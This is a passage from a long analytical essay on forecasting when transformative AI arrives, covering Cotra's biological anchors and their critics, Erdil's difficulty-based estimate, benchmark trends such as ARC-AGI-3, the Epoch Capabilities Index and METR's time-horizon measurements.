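(The 2.8 is what remains of the forecast after dividing out algorithmic progress. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

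Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. The comparison makes Cotra's forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because her growth rate was due to drop to about 2.5-fold after 2025.

Cotra wrote that, of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's performance. The compute required had fallen 44-fold over that period, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow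 benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need progress on several problems at once.

The study's rate of progress and Cotra's adjusted rate both turned out to be too slow. The study's halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold progress a year, which Cotra lowered to 1.3. That adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error on this input, and the study's estimate accounts for the rest. Alexander cites later research that found the rate of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and researchers had already found most of the savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

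Cotra made this worse by capping the total gain from better algorithms at between 2 and 5 orders of magnitude, with a cap of 3 for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach the 3-order cap in a little over six years. Correcting only the growth rate in her spreadsheet would therefore have made algorithmic progress for that anchor stop in 2026.

The "measured" rate of algorithmic progress is also an estimate, and it is fairly high compared with the 2.2-fold a year implied by Epoch AI's two-thirds estimate. But that lower rate goes with fivefold annual growth in compute, and multiplying the two gives 11-fold growth a year, almost the same total. The total therefore seems more reliable than its division between compute and algorithms.

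Alexander says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves its estimate for AGI to 2030. In Crox's February 2025 recalculation, the faster growth rates accounted for only part of this shift, bringing full automation of the economy forward from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from an estimate of present capability.

Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes 4 more. A system at 2.5% therefore needs about 5.4 more orders of magnitude. Crox put the best systems at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32, compared with Davidson's original 10^36. This change alone moved the forecast date to 2032, and combined with the other change it moved the date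 to late 2028 in the central case. The average across a range of scenarios was 2030.

So a judgement about what AI could already do affected the date more than five years of data on compute and algorithms did. Crox acknowledged that this judgement is hard to check, and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. That range changes the date fairly little. On Davidson's curve, moving from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by a year and a half at the measured growth rate. Davidson's guess about the distance between 1% and 100% affects the date more, and observing current systems can't settle it directly.

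### Is biology the right place to look?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and he thinks people accept the comparison of computation only because they know too little about either to notice the difference. On his account, the date AGI arrives depends on how much researchers know about building AI, how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge, and how much computing is available, which is the only one of the three that forecasters can graph.

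Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned Cotra's report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the estimate works as a soft upper bound. If a brute-force route to transformative AI becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. The argument doesn't require the first such AI to resemble a brain, or even to use deep learning. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting such a bound.

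The reply succeeds against Yudkowsky's energy comparison, because a bound can be informative even if the first AGI uses computing in a completely different way. But it doesn't justify the 2050 date, because if 2050 was an upper bound, the central estimate should have been earlier. Cotra considered this and decided that other biases roughly cancelled it out, so she treated her result as "a rough central estimate". People who planned around a median of 2050 were also using it as a central estimate, and that use of the model has since failed.

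Yudkowsky also thought the brute-force route might not work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture was a strong contender, and that it was odd to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040 when deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade. Karnofsky has been right so far, since Alexander finds that the relationship between scale and performance has mostly held and that nothing since 2020 is the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky was still right about the direction. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better while they waited, and the first now looks likely.

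Yudkowsky's best argument was about algorithmic progress. He wrote that if the compute requirement halves every two to three years, then methods from 2006 should be able to match any AI result from 2021 with about 50 times as much computing. He found that absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep. The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the most inaccurate input, and anyone could have tested it this way in 2020 without new data.

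Yudkowsky also brought up Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely, and that Cotra's framework doesn't force anyone to a thirty-year answer. His own median was 40 years away, and some people he knew had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less. He also thought Moravec's forecast would look impressive for 1988 if transformative AI arrived within a few decades of 2010. The rule is weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander mentions in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute, that Yudkowsky had taken a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

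### How much depends on one or two numbers?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even re-running evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. But Nostalgebraist had added, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image classifiers, and Alexander concedes that this was the decisive flaw.

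The anchors themselves mattered much less, although they took up most of Cotra's effort and attracted most of the ridicule. According to Alexander, the output barely changes if the only anchor kept is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors cancel each other out.

He also claims that METR's measurements have ruled out the shortest horizons, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours but are still not AGI. This confuses METR's horizon, which measures what a finished model can do, with Cotra's, which measures how much data it takes to judge a change during training. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do an hour's work, that is some evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra expected, which would lower the compute requirement.

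Barnett argued that Cotra's final distribution was too narrow because she had given a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single growth rates for prices, spending and algorithms. He also thought prices would fall more slowly than she assumed. They had been halving about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he saw an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He concluded that the forecast should be wider and later.

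The first complaint was right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made it too, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. But as one reader pointed out under Barnett's post, wider uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely, so it should have raised Barnett's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030.

The second complaint was wrong. The reader suspected that computing for AI would get cheaper faster than computing in general because of specialised chips, and at the rate Epoch AI has since measured, prices halve about every 1.7 years. Even if the complaint had been right, it would have changed the forecast little. In the sketch above, where 12 orders of magnitude take 31 years, halving prices every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5 adds 3 years to the wait, while raising algorithmic progress to threefold a year shortens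 it by 15 years.

Karnofsky had claimed that every reasonable way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century, and in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* he defended nearly everything he had said against Barnett's criticisms. But forecasts that fall within this century can still differ by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, replacing each number with the one he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that intuition still played a central part.

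## Deciding how far present ability predicts future ability

Cotra's forecast made almost no use of what AI could already do, while a single judgement about AI's existing abilities moved Crox's date by several years. Before giving such evidence much weight, a forecaster has to decide whether what AI does well today is a good guide to what it will do later.

Ege Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), compares two forecasting methods. One extrapolates from what AI systems can do now and how fast they have improved. The other estimates how hard a task is to automate, based on the computing power of the human brain, the training data available, and the difficulty of telling a system whether it has succeeded. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to progress on tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, but that it misleads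 forecasters about tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks, so he thinks anyone who only extrapolates will badly underestimate that value.

### Forecasts that expected more of the same

Economists often prefer extrapolation. Robin Hanson used it in 2012, when he asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency and that computers would therefore do best at problems people could specify exactly. Deep learning overturned that assumption within a decade, and language models now do many tasks although nobody understands the steps inside them. Clear success criteria still help, but now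 because developers can use them for reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a reward when it succeeds.

Between 2012 and 2019, the leading method in AI was training on labelled examples, which suited prediction tasks. *Prediction Machines*, a book on the economics of AI from that period, described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Developers then switched to training on unlabelled data, and AI began to produce essays, pictures and code. The book's description was still partly accurate, since language models learn by predicting the next word, but it gave readers little reason to expect a machine that writes software.

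Erdil also reproduces a table from a 2016 article by Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer, on what AI could and couldn't do at the time. The table doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which Erdil considers the most noticeable abilities of AI in 2025.

Erdil picked these cases to support his argument, and forecasts based on difficulty have failed too. Moravec, for example, used an estimate of the brain's speed to arrive at 2010 as the date for human-level AI. Still, Erdil's cases show forecasters mistaking a limit of the current method for a limit of AI.

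Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs the calculation:

tasks affected = 20% exposed to language models × 23% worth automating = 4.6%

cost saving on those tasks = 30% of labour cost × 50% labour share = 15%

gain in output = 4.6% × (1/0.85 − 1) = 4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

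The first two percentages describe the AI of a particular moment, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not large language models (LLMs). If AI could do twice as many tasks and twice as large a share of them were worth automating, the gain would be 3.2%. Erdil accepts the estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". He objects that the calculation gives no value to anything AI can't yet do, which is a strange assumption for a ten-year forecast. Acemoglu's total could turn out about right if firms are slow to adopt AI, but his assumption about its abilities would still be wrong.

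### Erdil's forecast from difficulty

For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil starts from the fact that human brains can do them. He infers that four things would be enough to build a neural network that does the same:

- 10^15 operations a second to run it
- 10^24 operations to train it, which is that speed kept up for a billion seconds, or about 30 years
- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up
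- a learning algorithm of well under 100 megabytes (a limit he takes from the size of the genome), which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10^45 operations

Developers already have the first three for most tasks, so Erdil concludes that only the algorithm is missing. He doesn't know how much computing it would take to find one. He therefore spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the computing people have used so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45. He expects the cumulative total to grow a thousandfold, or 3 orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30:

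chance of human-level AI by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

| Assumption changed | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| People have used only 10^26 operations so far | 16% |
| The search needs at most 10^41 operations, Cotra's evolution anchor | 27% |
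| Only a hundredth of past computing counts as search | 18% |
| Computing grows 2.5-fold a year, not about 3.3-fold | 15% |

The result is not very sensitive to these numbers, but depends much more on the assumption that computing is what the search lacks. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, disputes this kind of assumption in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He agrees that rapid growth in computing makes AGI more likely, but only if every other necessary input is also growing. He thinks AGI also needs fundamental new ideas about intelligence, and that the number of people who have such ideas is growing slowly. Some of these ideas also depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers speeds progress very little.

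Benson-Tilsen also doubts that developers could fall back on re-running evolution. He expects a first attempt to produce basically nothing, and suspects that shortcuts meant to save computing would also cut off important parts of the search. Evolution also seems to require many sequential steps, which extra chips can't run in parallel. This is a serious problem for Erdil's calculation, because most AI computing goes to training models and serving users, which doesn't obviously bring anyone closer to a better learning algorithm.

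The even spread of probability also shares a weakness with Cotra's anchors, because its only evidence about present capability is that the milestone hasn't arrived. At Erdil's growth rate, total computing rose about sixfold between March 2025 and September 2026. Repeating his calculation from the later date lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 from 20% to 16%, even though AI improved greatly in those 18 months.

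Reasoning from difficulty works better for predicting which tasks AI will learn first. Erdil expects AI to reach human level soonest where it has more data than people do and where evolution gave people less of a head start. Evolution had a very long time to refine sight and movement, but little time to refine scientific reasoning. Some economists had assumed that tasks requiring scientific skills would be hard for language models to automate, but Erdil predicted the opposite. Progress in mathematics has fit his prediction so far. By July 2026, OpenAI had credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem.

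### The first-step fallacy

An older warning is that forecasters can overestimate progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the belief that every improvement in AI is a step along a continuum that ends in real intelligence. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

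Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies the warning to the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, each of which somebody had hailed as a step towards something much more general. People play chess using general abilities such as planning and learning, so researchers hoped that a chess program would need them too. The AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that they learned only how to build programs for chess and similar board games.

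Mitchell quotes a prediction from a 2016 article that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million within a year. Neither happened. This is also a problem for Erdil's view that extrapolation is fairly safe for tasks AI already does, because cars could already drive themselves in some conditions. A trend in average performance doesn't show how long it will take to deal with the rare situations that make a car unsafe.

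Mitchell also criticises a rule Ng gave in 2016, that AI could probably soon automate any mental task a person does in under a second. She thinks it vastly underestimates how much unconscious perception goes into things people find easy. Ng was looking at current systems, which apparently made him too optimistic about those quick tasks and also led him to leave the abilities that came to matter most out of his table that year.

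Benson-Tilsen applies the warning to language models. When a person talks sensibly about an advanced branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person understands the objects involved and could recognise them in a new setting. He calls this a "broken inference" for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples. Developers pay much less attention to important abilities that take a long time to show and that nobody can score clearly.

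He also thinks that when a model does something impressive, people raise their estimate of how general the model is but fail to lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 10% chance of having general ability, and believes that a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a narrow one 10% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is general rises to 50%. If the forecaster then learns that narrow systems pass 60% of the time, that chance falls to 14%.

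Defenders of rapid timelines reply that sceptics have repeatedly named limits that AI then overcame. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly about a year later. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions and housekeeping robots among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and chatbots were in mass use within two years. Erdil adds that many arguments about the built-in limits of today's AI would have failed badly if applied to the AI of 2016.

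This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will never learn a particular task. It doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's argument, because he can accept that AI will keep passing tests and still doubt that the tests require general ability. He gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075, though he says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed.

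### Benchmarks that began near zero

Chollet helped design a benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to test for the ability to learn something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people can solve all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level a model completes is:

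(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.37%, or 0.5% in the foundation's April revision.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
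| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

There was no trend to extend in the spring, but there was one by July, and Alberto joked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that extending it would put the benchmark's saturation at the end of the year. A quick calculation supports him. The odds (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) had risen about 20-fold in the three months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, the best score would have been about 38% in early September and 97% by the end of the year. Astra did better than that, so extrapolation became useful as soon as scores were clearly above zero, even if its forecast was slightly low.

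Some of the early failure came from the test's software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Similar settings raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings, but the 62.7% is the figure to compare with the March results.

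The rise supports Erdil's view. Before launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. ARC Prize also expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. But with OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Benson-Tilsen's objection still applies, because developers may have trained for this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with the benchmark's two earlier versions, since Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly although the prompt didn't mention it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the new format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When one game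 combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These findings make a high score weaker evidence of general ability, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles.

AI models also scored near zero on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, until December 2024, when OpenAI claimed 25% for its model o3. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI reports 98% for Astra in September 2026. The two scores cover different sets of problems, and both come from the company that built the models, so they show rapid progress but not its exact pace.

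Benchmark scores can stay low for years even as training compute grows. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark stayed below 20% from 2019 until 2024, while the compute used for the largest training runs grew by a factor of thousands. Scores rose after researchers found ways for models to adapt or reason while working on a problem. Language models that can't do this still do poorly on the benchmark.

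Scores stayed low for a few months on ARC-AGI-3 and for five years on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, so a near-zero score is almost useless for predicting when a breakthrough will come. The sample is also biased towards rapid progress, because people pay most attention to tests that AI goes on to pass.

### What the scores leave open about jobs

A forecaster can't infer much about jobs from these results. Each mathematics problem has a checkable answer, and each game has fixed rules and a definite end. Most of the games take a person a few minutes. An employee may have to decide which problem is worth solving, get other people to cooperate, and wait months to find out whether the decision was right. ARC Prize says that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI.

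The scores also leave out cost, which matters for milestones such as HLMI that require machines to work more cheaply than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Paying people at ARC Prize's tester rates for one successful attempt at each of the 135 games would cost about $2,400, and Astra played only some of those games. Falling prices may soon close that gap. OpenAI has a more direct test of economic work, GDPval, which covers professional tasks, but it published no result for Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

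### Which evidence to use

Erdil, Benson-Tilsen and *ARC-AGI-3* give similar accounts of where AI improves fastest, though they disagree about a great deal else. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field with current reasoning models: the model knows enough about the field, and it can get exact feedback on whether it succeeded. Erdil also considers data and the cost of feedback, and Benson-Tilsen expects good results on short, scorable tasks with plenty of examples. A forecaster can check these conditions even for a task on which AI currently scores zero.

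| Task today | Next two years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI does part of it and scores are rising | Extend the trend | Reason from difficulty, and use the trend as a check |
| AI scores near zero, but feedback is quick and exact and practice material is plentiful | Allow for a sudden rise, and start extrapolating once scores are clearly above zero | Expect AI to learn it, with a range of several years for the date |
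| AI scores near zero, and feedback is slow or vague | Expect modest progress, with some chance of a breakthrough | Use a very wide range based on difficulty, including the chance that AI needs new ideas |

The two-year limit is a judgement. Erdil trusts present abilities for "a few years", but reasoning models changed the trend abruptly in 2024, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. Forecasters should give little weight to a date if the trend line takes ten years to reach the target.

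Forecasters should check that a test used the settings customers use before they treat a low score as a lack of ability. To judge whether a high score reflects general ability, they should look for results on unfamiliar tasks that developers couldn't have trained for. If a milestone requires near-perfect reliability, as driving does, they should extrapolate the rate of serious failures instead of the average score.

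A forecast that puts the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028 should rely on coding trends, because AI already does hours of skilled programming. Today's coding scores are almost irrelevant to predicting when a machine could replace a surgeon. That forecast should start from how a machine could get enough practice and how long it takes to learn whether an operation went well.

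## Putting present ability on a scale

To extend a trend, forecasters need a number for how capable AI is now. The four main measures are a model's score on a single benchmark, its error in predicting text, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of task it can complete. The formula behind each measure determines how much progress a given improvement counts as, and therefore how steep the trend looks.

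### A single benchmark score

A percentage score can't rise at a steady rate for long, because it stops at 100. Forecasters often get around this by converting it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2, and the scale has no upper limit. A forecaster can then fit a straight line, much as in the earlier calculation for ARC-AGI-3.

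The conversion works badly near the ends of the scale. On a test with 200 questions, going from 100 correct answers to 133 raises the log-odds by 0.7, and so does going from 198 to 199. One lucky guess near the top therefore counts as much as 33 extra correct answers in the middle. Also, if 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a forecaster who doesn't know this will think that progress has stalled.

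Even in the middle of its range, a benchmark may be a poor guide to anything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) checked how well individual benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons. Among the 18 of its 38 benchmarks with enough data, the median benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in time horizons. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

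### Prediction error and the Direct Approach

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and nobody has to write test questions to measure it. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula:

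loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect predictor. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss, which more training can remove.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, uses this formula to set a target level of compute. It starts from how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. A perfect judge gains evidence at a rate roughly equal to the reducible loss, so the text needed for 99% confidence is about:

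tokens needed = slowdown × ln(99) / reducible loss

The slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge to tell a model's writing from a human's. If experts couldn't distinguish a model's scientific papers from human scientists' papers after reading them in full, the model could presumably do the work of writing such papers. The resulting compute figure is meant as an upper bound, like Karnofsky's version of the biological anchors.

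DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a reducible loss of about 0.25. A perfect judge would need about 19 tokens to tell its text from a human's. If a human judge needs ten times as many, and the target is a paper of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall about 54-fold. Under DeepMind's formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, so the whole reduction takes 11 orders of magnitude more compute, for a total near 10^35 FLOP. If the human judge instead needs 100 times as many tokens as the perfect judge, the total is about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, so a tenfold change in the assumption about human judges changes the compute required by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

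Loss is also a poor measure of today's models. Companies seldom publish it, and two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason towards correct answers. This doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting ordinary text, so a forecaster who tracked only loss could miss the progress.

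### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its index to get past saturation. Old models took easy tests and new ones take hard tests, but enough models have taken both kinds for researchers to join the tests into one long scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that every score follows one formula:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point.

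The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The search did not use release dates or training compute, so the researchers did not assume the steady rise in ability that they found over time.

The formula also explains why benchmarks saturate so quickly. The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. On an invented benchmark with a slope of 3, that gain would raise the best score from 16% to 50% in one year and to 84% in the next. With a slope of 6, the score would rise from 4% to 96% over the same two years.

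The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixes one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. That makes one unit on the WinoGrande-based scale about 24 index points. Because the index's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

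The growth rate of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) is about 13 index points a year, close to Epoch AI's newer figure of 14 points a year since September 2024. But Ho and colleagues also fitted a line with one bend, in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before the bend and 0.69 after it, or roughly 8 and 16 index points a year.

That 1.95-fold acceleration just missed the twofold threshold they had set for reporting one. Their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. So a bend in the index is a reason to look for other evidence, and shouldn't count as a discovery by itself.

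#### What the index can and can't predict

The index does predict time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this implies that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year. If the trend continues, ability reaches about 4.4 in October 2028, which the researchers translate into a horizon of 17 weeks. However, the formula gives about 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published 17 weeks makes sense only if a week includes nights and weekends, but METR counts working time.

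The index also provides another way to estimate algorithmic progress. Within a family of models trained by the same method, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, ability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of ln(compute). At fixed compute, frontier models improved by about 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This is two to three times the rates in earlier sections, and it implies that better methods account for slightly more than half of all progress instead of a third. But the plausible range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year, mostly because the estimated effect of compute differs among the three families.

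A single number per model hides some differences. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress, so a forecaster shouldn't give much weight to which one ranks first.

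### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its scale has a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that METR assigned a length of eight hours each.

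Skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the longer tasks, and METR paid them bonuses for success and speed. METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. One very slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary mean. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

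For each model, METR fits a curve with two unknowns, *h* and β:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln task length))

This is nearly the same formula as the index uses, except that human working time replaces a difficulty inferred from AI scores. When a task's length equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A large β means that success falls off sharply as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

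horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracketed term becomes 1/4. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but both doubled about every 205 days.

A model may repeatedly fail some tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so trying twice doesn't guarantee success. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do.

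### A worked case: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve:

1/β = ln(289 / 27) / ln(4) = 1.71

95% horizon = 289 × (1/19)^1.71 ≈ 2 minutes

| Success rate | Horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 289 minutes (METR's figure) |
| 80% | 27 minutes (METR's figure) |
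| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The bottom rows matter most to anyone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised, but they have the least evidence. METR had hardly any tasks near the two-minute answer, because the single-step tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and most of the others take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates jump between the two groups, which a single smooth curve can't reproduce. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the human times don't measure difficulty very well.

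Extending the curve to 95% also magnifies any small error in the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon had been 20 minutes, the 95% horizon would be 1 minute, and if it had been 35 minutes, the 95% horizon would be 3.3 minutes. Measuring a 95% success rate directly to within about two percentage points would take around 120 independent tasks of roughly the right length, equal to 70% of the original suite. At success rates this high, a few broken tasks could account for most of the failures. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, though it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

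### Where the tasks run out

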